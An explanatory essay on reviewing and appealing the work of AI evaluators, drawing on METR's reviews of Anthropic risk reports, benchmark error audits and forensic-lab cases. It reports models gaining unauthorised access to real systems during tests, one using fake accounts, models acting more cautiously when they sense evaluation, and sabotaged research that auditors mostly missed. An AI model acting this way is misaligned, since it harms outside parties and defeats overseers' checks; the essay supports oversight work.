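# Who Checks the AI Evaluators: Review, Appeal and Conflicts of Interest in AI Assessment Bodies

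## What do AI assessment bodies do, and what depends on their results?

AI assessment bodies are organisations that test, rate, audit or certify AI systems or the companies that make them. People in the field usually call these bodies evaluators and the companies developers. Evaluators include non-profits, businesses and government offices, and the large developers also have their own test teams. Most of the specialised bodies date from 2023 or later and are still working out their methods. The journalist Jacek Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit of a frontier developer, meaning one that builds the most capable models of the day.

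### The kinds of assessment body

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, is probably the best-known independent evaluator. It tests AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks on their own) on hard software problems, and it increasingly reviews what developers write about their own risks. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the danger from agents that developers use internally.

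Apollo Research, in London, focuses on whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory under the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, studies how models behave and why. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce researchers gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for every evaluator because a model that can infer who is asking may behave better during an evaluation than it does with customers.

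Commercial testers publish or sell comparisons of models. Artificial Analysis runs new models through a fixed set of tests and ranks them on a public leaderboard that shows their scores, prices and speeds. Other outside groups build tests for developers to run, and that work can also cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. One evaluation partner had built all four tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

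Governments have their own testers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines models from the leading developers for dangerous abilities and, increasingly, for misbehaviour. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce and has published evaluations of AI models, including some from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Certification is an older trade than AI evaluation. BSI, the British standards body, inspects organisations against written standards and issues certificates to those that pass. The usual standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Certifiers normally hold accreditation, which is formal recognition by an oversight body that they are competent and impartial for a stated kind of work. European Union member states also designate notified bodies, which certify that products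 meet EU law.

Developers' own teams also assess their models, with access that few outsiders can match. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes one such programme, which combines fixed tests for known problems, monitoring of models during training and in use, and stress tests that OpenAI calls "adversarial auditing". Developers usually publish a selection of results in a system card, a report on tests, risks and safeguards released with a new model. A bad result may delay their own product, which gives developers a clear conflict of interest (a tie or incentive that could reasonably be expected to bias an evaluator's judgement).

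Internal checks can miss things even when they are unbiased. Anthropic found three of its four security incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth only after it began assembling transcripts for METR and noticed a batch that the first search had overlooked. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. The outside investigation was useful here without anyone at METR having to spot anything, because preparing the files exposed the gap.

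### Scores, evaluations, audits and certificates

Press reports often use these words loosely, although the person who issues each one is claiming something different.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme. Whoever publishes a score claims that a particular model, run in a particular way, did this well on those tasks, and any wider conclusion is the reader's own. METR's "time horizon", for example, measures a model's ability by the length of task it completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In a note on the measure's limitations, one of its main authors at METR (2026) complained that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence does not support. A common mistake is to read the horizon as the length of time an AI can work independently.

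A pre-release evaluation is a judgement about what a model can do or is inclined to do, made before the developer releases it. It may draw on benchmarks and whatever else the evaluator has had the time and access to examine. In June 2026 METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations. The tasks were meant to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, but they were not hard enough. METR still concluded, partly from a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR called the evaluation preliminary.

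An audit in the financial sense is stricter. Someone independent, with access to a company's records, checks its claims against criteria fixed in advance and vouches for the outcome. METR has said that it does not claim to have audited anyone or to provide meaningful oversight, and that it made the point because people were confused about its role. Few of the developers' claims may be precise enough to audit anyway. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that their claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity. She wants outside groups to investigate at this stage, in a way closer to ordinary science than to checking a list of claims.

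A certifier that issues a certificate is stating that an organisation or product met a written standard at the time of the assessment. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied its certifier that it has proper procedures for managing AI, but a buyer cannot infer from this that any given model is safe.

### What depends on the results

Developers hold back products because of test results. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it had paused some work on its Astra model after internal evaluations found significant progress in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI was acting on its own tests, and it could have chosen to interpret the results more leniently.

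Most customers lack the means to test models at length, so they consult leaderboards, and a purchasing department may ask the supplier for a certificate. Some laws now also impose duties related to testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

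Legislators use evaluators as witnesses. On 30 September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified before a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing on attacks by AI agents. His written evidence, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), presented METR's contribution as reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems do, and senators have few other sources of such information.

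Evaluators may take on a larger role. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to slow the improvement of their models and proposed that embedded evaluators, outsiders working within the companies with privileged access, confirm the slowdown. If governments and rival companies came to rely on that confirmation, an evaluator's mistake would affect them as well as its client. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions persisted about the state of the science and the field's independence.

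Evaluators can make two kinds of error. A false clearance passes a dangerous or non-compliant system, and the people that system hurts may never have heard of the test. A false alarm faults an acceptable system, which can delay the developer by months and deprive customers of a useful product.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page account of whether its models could cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, highlights that Anthropic raised its rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend.

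Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that rating with a chain of eight claims. The company argues first that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. It then argues that the misalignment it knows about should do little harm, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and that the expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. Two further claims concern monitoring and restrictions, which the company argues would probably stop a catastrophe if a model did misbehave. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats, and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering a misaligned model is low. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is a very clear case of self-review (assessing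 something that one helped to design, build or advise on).

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording and clarified some points after hearing Anthropic's comments, but says it altered none of its conclusions.

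Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they disagreed with Anthropic about why. They thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

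This endorsement is much weaker than the shared word "low" suggests. METR relies mostly on one of Anthropic's eight claims, the one about limited abilities, and each new model is likely to weaken it. The claim is also hard to test. In June, METR's own hardest tasks had failed to establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities. Those tasks concerned research and software rather than covert action, but the result hardly suggests that evaluators have plenty of adequate tests. A section heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), describes METR as questioning the methodology while affirming the low risk. A reader who noticed only the affirmation would get the wrong idea of how safe the next model will be.

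METR had drawn a similar distinction in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's previous report. METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed very little, and had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising the results. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

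In October, the internal version of the Risk Report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing in METR's review, but an outsider who read both the review and the public Risk Report still couldn't tell whether the examples were alarming or METR had made too much of a few odd cases. Anthropic may well have had good reasons for withholding them, since a detailed account of where monitoring fails is useful to anyone who wants to evade it.

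Giving the evaluator better access does not solve this and can widen the gap. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. That second judgement is important, and outsiders have to take much of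 it on trust. The problem is not universal, however. In its Frontier Risk Report on the four developers, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

Cotra accepts that outside scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but she does not think they should also have to trust an evaluator's judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, others can form their own view, and it becomes harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

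Developers can respond to an assessor's findings. AISI had asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examined all nine transcripts and published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside a separate report from AISI. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. This matters to customers because only improved training would give them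 reason to expect the same good behaviour outside a test.

Anthropic could argue with AISI because it had the transcripts, and with METR because it had the full Risk Report and saw the review before anyone else. A university scientist or a worried customer has no such access and would need a challenge procedure, meaning a set way to test, dispute or overturn a result. The most familiar kind is an appeal, in which someone other than the original decision-maker reconsiders the finding. An appeal requires one person with the standing to bring it and another who can see the evidence and is independent of both sides. It is hard to say who would fill either role for METR's October judgement.

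## Why should evaluators be open to challenge themselves?

Appeals against an evaluator's findings cost money and take up the time of scarce experts, so they are worth hearing only if evaluators ought to be open to challenge. The main reason they should be is that an evaluator could pass systems that ought to fail, and nobody could tell this from the results alone. In the same way, nobody could tell from looking at driving licences that an examiner had passed bad drivers. People sometimes argue instead from fairness, saying that evaluators test developers, so someone should test the evaluators. That argument is weak, since driving examiners test learners and nobody thinks the learners should test them in return.

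A better argument has four premises:

1. People act on evaluators' results, with serious consequences.
2. Evaluators make mistakes and have interests of their own.
3. Readers usually can't see a mistake in the result itself.
4. Review would find or deter enough mistakes to be worth its cost.

If all of these claims are true, evaluators should be open to review. Most of the serious disagreement is about whether the benefits of review outweigh its drawbacks.

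### Testing the premises

Evaluators may be influential even when their results don't stop a model. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, a forum post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that, as far as its author knows, no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or constrain a model. But the author also complains that outsiders take the evaluators' silence about extinction as a sign that nothing is urgent. If outsiders do read silence this way, a false clearance would do harm by reassuring them about a dangerous model.

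Evaluators make mistakes. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how NIST, the US government's measurement institute, regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems but for years did not measure how error rates differed between demographic groups. It therefore overlooked that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. NIST began measuring these differences after Gender Shades, an audit by an outside group, the Algorithmic Justice League. That case is old, and the fault was an omission rather than a wrong number. More recently, an evaluation partner made a cruder mistake when it accidentally connected Claude's test environment to the open internet.

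Evaluators' interests are harder to weigh. Developers decide whether an evaluator gets access, when, and on what confidentiality terms. The ControlAI adviser reports that insiders said they could not publicly oppose the companies without losing that access. These remarks are anonymous and were relayed by an opponent of the whole enterprise, and METR did publish a harsh review of Anthropic's risk report in October. Still, an evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill has a reason to be tactful, whether or not it acts on that reason.

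Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Hinton state drug laboratory in Massachusetts, faked test results, and in 2017 the state's highest court dismissed over 21,000 drug convictions because of her misconduct, according to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General. A certificate with an invented result looks like any other certificate. *Bulletin* (2016), a blog post on the Inspector General's follow-up report, describes a subtler problem at the laboratory, which had tested some samples several times with inconsistent results but typically reported only the final one. An AI evaluator could do much the same with no bad intent. Models' answers vary from run to run, and someone who sees a single score can't tell whether it came from the first run or the fifth.

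Other chemists in the Hinton building saw that something was wrong and complained repeatedly, but supervisors told them it was none of their concern, according to GBH's *Dookhan Sole Bad Actor in Drug Lab Scandal* (2014). The New England Innocence Project's *Annie Dookhan is Not the Point* (2014) blames the lack of feedback independent of management, which left the problems invisible to the outside world. The group advocates for defendants, but its explanation fits what the chemists said.

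Publishing methods helps expose some errors. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, describes disclosure of an audit's scope and methods as critical to the audit's credibility, especially where no common standard exists. A careful reader of NIST's methods could have noticed that the demographic comparison was missing. Publishing methods would not have exposed Dookhan, because she wasn't following them.

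The evidence that review is worth the effort is weaker. We know about these failures because somebody eventually looked, so we can't use them to estimate how many errors remain undiscovered or how many a given kind of review would catch. Review can also take a lot of effort and clear nearly everyone. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Inspector General Cunha Releases Hinton Drug Lab Report Finding Dookhan Acted Alone* (2014) reports that a 15-month investigation found no other chemist had intentionally falsified results. Deterrence is even harder to measure, because misconduct that never happened can't be counted. Small, well-targeted checks on influential results are plausibly worth the effort, but it is doubtful that a full investigation of every evaluator would be.

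### A court case about questioning the measurer

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question in *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors had submitted sworn certificates from state laboratory analysts to prove that a seized substance was cocaine. The defendant objected that the analysts should testify in person, but the trial court admitted the certificates and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that admitting the certificates violated his Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against him.

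The certificates said only that the substance "was found to contain: Cocaine". At the time of the trial, Melendez-Diaz did not know which tests the analysts had performed, whether the tests were routine, or whether interpreting the results took judgement or skills that the analysts might lack. Massachusetts replied that cross-examination would add little to neutral scientific testing. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority of the US Supreme Court, doubted that the testing was neutral. Law enforcement agencies ran most American forensic laboratories, and an analyst who answers a police request may feel pressure to help the prosecution. A dishonest analyst might back down under oath, and the prospect of cross-examination might deter fraud. Cross-examination could also reveal that an honest analyst was badly trained. Scalia cited a study in which invalid forensic testimony had contributed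 to 60% of the overturned convictions examined.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting, thought that cross-examination was a poor way to find errors in a scientific test and that running another test was better. He argued that an analyst who performs hundreds of tests a year won't remember a particular one, and that it isn't obvious whom to question, since one person may prepare the sample, another read the printout, a third calibrate the machine and a fourth certify that everyone followed procedure. Melendez-Diaz could have had the bags tested himself but didn't, and he never argued that they held something other than cocaine. Scalia conceded that there might be other and sometimes better ways to check a result, but said that the Constitution guarantees cross-examination. He added that some tests, such as autopsies, cannot be repeated.

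The ruling applies only partly to AI. Scalia wrote that the outcome would be the same even if every analyst had the scientific skill of Marie Curie and the honesty of Mother Teresa. The right belongs to a person accused of a crime, however good the laboratory is. A developer whose model scores poorly is not on trial and has no comparable right. The argument about accuracy does apply to AI, and Kennedy's point is strong there. If someone else can rerun an AI test, they will usually learn more from doing so than from questioning the first evaluator. Questioning matters more when nobody can repeat the work, perhaps because the developer has withdrawn the model or the finding rests on judgement about confidential documents. METR's October review relied largely on such judgement.

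If evaluations are to be tested by questioning, it helps to question the person who did the work. According to SCOTUSblog's *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that the confrontation right comes into play when an expert supports an opinion by relaying an absent analyst's statements. The Court left open whether the analyst's statements were "testimonial", as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS addresses half of the Confrontation Clause analysis on substitute expert testimony* (2024) points out. A similar problem can arise in AI evaluation, where an evaluator's director may be able to defend a report in general terms without knowing why a colleague threw out six of the runs.

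Dookhan's case shows the danger of relying on questioning alone. From June 2009, defendants in Massachusetts could insist on questioning the analyst, but it was a colleague who told a supervisor that Dookhan had not properly signed out samples and seemed to have forged initials in the records. According to the Boston Bar Association's *Drug Lab Crisis Task Force Report* (2022), managers at first did nothing. In June 2011 they removed her from laboratory analysis and began investigating 90 samples. According to the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, the State Police later discovered the misconduct that led to the office's review.

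The justices also disagreed about how much of a burden testifying would place on analysts. Kennedy calculated that, even if 95% of drug cases ended in plea bargains, each of Philadelphia's 18 drug analysts would have to testify in more than 69 trials a year, and each of Cleveland's six in 117. Scalia called it "wildly unrealistic" to assume, as these figures did, that every defendant who went to trial would insist on the analyst's presence. Many states already gave defendants some form of this right, and their courts continued to function. Defence lawyers also rarely want an analyst to testify if the testimony will only confirm that the powder was cocaine.

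Scalia approved of an arrangement, already used in several states, that keeps the cost down. The prosecution gives notice that it will rely on an analyst's report, and the defendant has a fixed period in which to demand that the analyst appear. An AI evaluator could likewise publish its result and methods, then answer detailed questions only if someone objected within a set time. However, developers may have less reason than defendants to avoid pointless objections, which may irritate a jury but might let a developer delay an unfavourable result for a month.

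### What "the same procedures" could mean

The demand that evaluators face the same procedures as AI systems can mean several things, but it can't sensibly mean identical procedures. Testers can copy a model, ask it the same question a thousand times and wipe its memory between attempts, which can't be done with a committee. They also deceive models at length to see how the models behave under pressure, and it would be inappropriate to treat the staff of an evaluator such as METR that way.

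On a looser reading, evaluators should face procedures that serve the same function as those used on models. If a stress test is meant to show how a model fails, a proficiency test, for example, might show how an evaluator fails. In a proficiency test, the organisers give an evaluator a sample whose true properties they know and the evaluator does not. Replication applies to evaluators almost unchanged, since a back-check, meaning an independent repeat of an evaluator's measurement, does roughly what a repeated trial does for a model.

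A third view is that scrutiny should be proportional to the evaluator's influence. A student who posts a small benchmark shouldn't need an appeals panel, but an evaluator whose findings could persuade a government that a developer had slowed down probably should have one.

Readers can't see errors in an evaluator's results, so there has to be a procedure that exposes them, whether or not it resembles a test of a model. Errors can have serious consequences and review is expensive, which is a reason to spend more on reviewing evaluators whose results have more influence. Matching the amount of review to influence is not enough, since an influential evaluator could fill in many forms without anyone learning whether its measurements were right.

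Influence here means how much people rely on a result, which has little to do with the size of the organisation. It can also change quickly. A benchmark that began as a side project may end up in developers' launch announcements, and by then its author may have lost interest in maintaining it.

### Who reviews the reviewers?

If evaluators need reviewers, the reviewers presumably need reviewers too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz took up this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). The title comes from the Roman satirist Juvenal, who suggested that guarding a wife was useless because one couldn't trust the guards. A second set of guards would need a third, and so on, but Hurwicz observes that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available".

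Hurwicz separates the game that the rules describe, where players choose only among legal strategies, from the one people really play. In this "true game", they can also choose illegal strategies, such as taking a bribe or, in an evaluator's case, suppressing a result. Under a strong definition, enforcement succeeds if every player finds each illegal strategy less attractive than some legal one. Hurwicz thinks this is too strict, because a normally honest player may lose by staying honest when everyone else cheats, so he prefers a somewhat weaker standard. On either standard, the chain of guards can end once it reaches people who have some reason to behave well other than being guarded themselves.

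He offers several such reasons. Some people are honest and have the power to restrain others. He calls them intervenors and thinks well-functioning societies try to choose their judges from among them. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption below them. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one of his examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials advanced their careers by running a sting operation that ended in arrests.

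Hurwicz also describes guards in a circle. The first guards the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first watches the third. This is the model for evaluators who review one another. Hurwicz says it works if being watched makes the guards truthful, which is a large assumption. The three guards could also agree to split the treasure. Evaluators are more likely to go easy on a colleague who will review them next year, and publishing the reviews would make such leniency more embarrassing.

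In court systems, appeals end because the rules make the final court's decision binding, even though its judges may be wrong. Appeals of AI evaluations could likewise end after one round, provided that the panel's members came from outside the dispute and gave their reasons in public.

Public replication doesn't need a final authority. If an evaluator publishes its tasks, settings and transcripts, and the model is available, any competent group can repeat the work and anyone else can check that group. The checking could continue indefinitely, but nobody has to trust whoever comes last. Replication fails when the important evidence is private, as it was in METR's assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

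Another reason to stop adding rounds of review is that each round catches fewer errors than the last. Suppose an evaluator gets ten results in a hundred wrong, and each round catches half of the remaining errors. The first round removes five errors, the second two or three, and the third about one. If every round takes the same effort, another round soon takes more effort than the remaining errors justify. These figures are invented, and catching half the errors each time would require each reviewer to have different blind spots from the last, which is optimistic in a field where reviewers tend to read the same papers.

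Hurwicz calls his own evidence "casual empiricism", and he mentions Prohibition as a law nobody managed to enforce. His lecture shows that an endless chain of guards isn't inevitable, but it can't show whether a particular scheme for reviewing AI evaluators would work.

### When checking becomes a ritual

More checking could produce less knowledge. In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification*, the accounting scholar Michael Power described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, which spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. The worry is that an audit can satisfy a demand for accountability without revealing much about what it is supposed to check.

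This could happen to AI evaluators. A reviewer could confirm that an evaluator has a conflict-of-interest policy, complete records and the right signatures without rerunning any tasks. The evaluator would then have good reason to hire another compliance officer instead of another researcher. Scrutiny can also make people examine themselves less thoroughly. BSA, a software trade group, told NTIA that forcing companies to publish their internal assessments would make those assessments less thorough. BSA's members would rather not publish them, but the effect it describes is plausible.

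Power's later work is less gloomy than the subtitle. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) concludes that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it. Power (2024) explains in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* that he developed the model partly in response to critics who had pressed him on how the effects of the audit society persist and change. Paperwork can also be useful. Massachusetts investigators blamed poor training and a lack of professional standards for creating the conditions in which Dookhan could operate, and a routine inspection of procedures might well have found both problems.

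A useful way to judge a check is to ask whether it could show that the evaluator's result was wrong. A back-check can, because it repeats the measurement and the second result may contradict the first. A review of the files may find that a form is missing. This matters more if the form would have recorded how many runs the evaluator discarded than if it would have recorded who attended the annual ethics training.

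### Reputation, opinions and scarce experts

Reputation gives evaluators some reason to be accurate, since an evaluator known for bad results will lose its audience. One of the main researchers behind METR's time horizon publicly complained that people read too much into it, which people who care only about attention don't usually do. But an evaluator's reputation suffers only when its errors come to light. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had a famous name to protect and still approved Enron's accounts. Evaluators also need a good reputation with the developers who control access, and those developers may prefer an evaluator that is easy to work with, while readers want one that is accurate. Independent review makes reputation more useful because it gives readers something to base their opinion on.

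An evaluator's finding can be a necessary step towards a model's release, even if somebody else makes the decision. Evaluators should therefore be open to challenge even though they only offer opinions and don't release models or harm anyone directly. The UK's AISI, for example, has said that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". Massachusetts made a similar argument in *Melendez-Diaz*, saying that the analysts had accused nobody because their findings counted against the defendant only in combination with other evidence. The US Supreme Court answered that the analysts had proved one fact necessary for his conviction. Financial auditors also give opinions, and NTIA notes that they can be liable for false assurance.

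The objection is a reasonable argument against heavy penalties. People should be free to publish a tentative view of a model without fear of ruin, and an evaluator that faced a lawsuit over every mistake would probably publish very little. Asking an evaluator to show its evidence and answer criticism is much less burdensome. That request becomes more reasonable the more firmly the evaluator states a conclusion and the more it invites others to rely on that conclusion.

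The shortage of experts is a more practical difficulty. A commenter on the ControlAI adviser's post compared the movement of staff between developers and evaluators to that between Wall Street and its regulators, and defended it because expertise is rare. If the commenter is right, barring everyone with a past connection might leave nobody to do the reviews. But a review by old colleagues starts to look like Hurwicz's circle of guards on friendly terms.

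Many checks don't require someone who could have done the original evaluation. A statistician from medicine can tell whether 38 tasks are enough to support a conclusion, and a security engineer can check whether a supposedly sealed test environment has an internet connection. Reviewers can also check only a sample of results, or only the disputed ones. The few people who understand frontier models well could then spend their time on the questions that need their expertise, such as whether a model might have recognised the test and changed its behaviour in response.

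## Which procedures used on AI systems could be used on evaluators?

Developers publish documents about their models, let outsiders test them, report incidents, review models before release and sometimes withdraw them. An evaluator could go through a version of each procedure, though some would catch many more problems than others.

| Procedure | What it would mean for an evaluator | What it would catch | What it would miss |
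|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of methods | Publishing tasks, settings, exclusions and uncertainty | Missing comparisons, small samples, overstated conclusions | Bugs in the code, and work that departed from the stated method |
| Replication | Letting someone else repeat the measurement or re-mark the answers | Wrong answer keys, faulty marking, lucky runs | Flaws in the design that the second group copies |
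| Adversarial testing | Examining models whose faults only the organisers know | Missed dangers, and false alarms about sound models | Weakness against faults unlike the planted ones |
| Incident reporting | Telling others when its own tests go wrong | Faults that several evaluators share | Failures that nobody noticed or admitted |
| Review before release | Having an outsider check the plan and the draft report | Choices made to suit the result | Many mistakes made while running the test |
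| Withdrawal | Retracting a result or retiring a test | Nothing new, but it discourages further use of a bad result | Decisions people have already made |

### Publishing methods

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (AAIMES), a group of government institutes, recommends that evaluators explain what a test is for, how it works, which version and settings of the model they used, how uncertain the results are and whether they have conflicts of interest. Knowing the uncertainty can change how people read a leaderboard. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its score on similar questions runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87% may be no better.

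The network's technical guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also tells evaluators to keep full logs and record which settings they tried and discarded. Those records would show whether an evaluator had reported only the last of several runs, as the Massachusetts drug laboratory sometimes did.

Even a careful reader cannot detect some errors from a published report. In *Auditing the Audit*, a small case study of two models, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) describe mistakes they made while checking five safety benchmarks for flaws. They made small edits to the questions to see whether scores changed only when they should. One type of edit never reached the text that the scoring program used, so on two benchmarks every "edited" question was identical to the original. A reader would have seen stable scores and concluded that the benchmarks were robust. Their own check missed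 the fault because it examined a different part of the code. While repairing this fault they introduced another, which they found only by inspecting the raw outputs.

Even complete records may not reveal a fault that somebody has hidden. For *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), an expert carried out ten AI safety experiments honestly and then produced 12 sabotaged versions. The researchers gave 25 auditors the final reports, code, results and activity logs. The auditors had AI assistance, could run further experiments and spent up to 90 minutes on each case. When the researchers compared a random audit of sabotaged work with a random audit of honest work, the auditor of the sabotaged work was the more suspicious 59% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. Auditors fully identified a planted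 fault in 17% of their opportunities, and 16 of the 33 faults were not even partially identified by anyone.

This is close to what a reviewer of an evaluator would have to do, and the results are discouraging. Honest mistakes may be easier to find because nobody has tried to disguise them, and a reviewer with a week would probably do better than one with 90 minutes. Pooling the auditors' reports helped because different people found different faults, although someone would still have to identify the correct diagnoses. Publication is still worth requiring, mostly because it lets other people repeat the work.

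### Replication and the errors it found

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, made by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, published a check of the official answers to the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. One of its agents and independent experts compared the answers with published research and found that 29% (±3.7 percentage points) directly conflicted with peer-reviewed literature. Ríos (2025) reports in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the literature supported about half of the answers and that the remaining fifth or so depended on interpretation.

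The exam's design probably contributed to the problem. Its makers wanted questions that leading models failed, but a model also appears to fail when its answer is right and the answer key is wrong. Selecting for difficulty therefore also selects for bad questions. The usual remedy is careful review, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

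About a month after announcing the exam, Scale AI offered rewards to people who reported major errors in the exam's questions. A complaint channel like this catches an error only if someone with the right expertise happens to look at the question and bothers to report it. FutureHouse reviewed a whole category of questions, so it could estimate an error rate as well as find individual errors.

The exam's makers responded with their own expert review and revised their paper, estimating an error rate of 18% for a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. A different way of counting expert disagreement raised it to 25%. Part of the gap between the two groups' estimates therefore comes from what they count as an error, and neither figure applies to the whole exam. On either estimate, a model that answered every question in these subjects correctly would have a substantial share of its answers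 marked wrong.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted. HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, which Artificial Analysis now includes in its Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The dispute led to a better test, but the new version also needs an independent check, as the history of a popular coding benchmark shows.

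SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software by running automatic tests on each fix. Many of its problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept 500. Developers widely used this smaller set, SWE-bench Verified, to advertise new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of all 138, the tests rejected correct solutions that were not written in a particular way. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that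 the instructions had not mentioned.

The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, not the other 362 in the benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the 500. The choice of problems also affected what kind of error the engineers could find, because tests that reject correct work are likely to be found among the problems that o3 failed, while tests that accept bad work would more often be among those it passed.

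On a leaderboard, a test that rejects correct solutions is unfair to the developer. In an evaluation of dangerous abilities, the same fault makes a model look weaker than it is and could contribute to the model being wrongly cleared.

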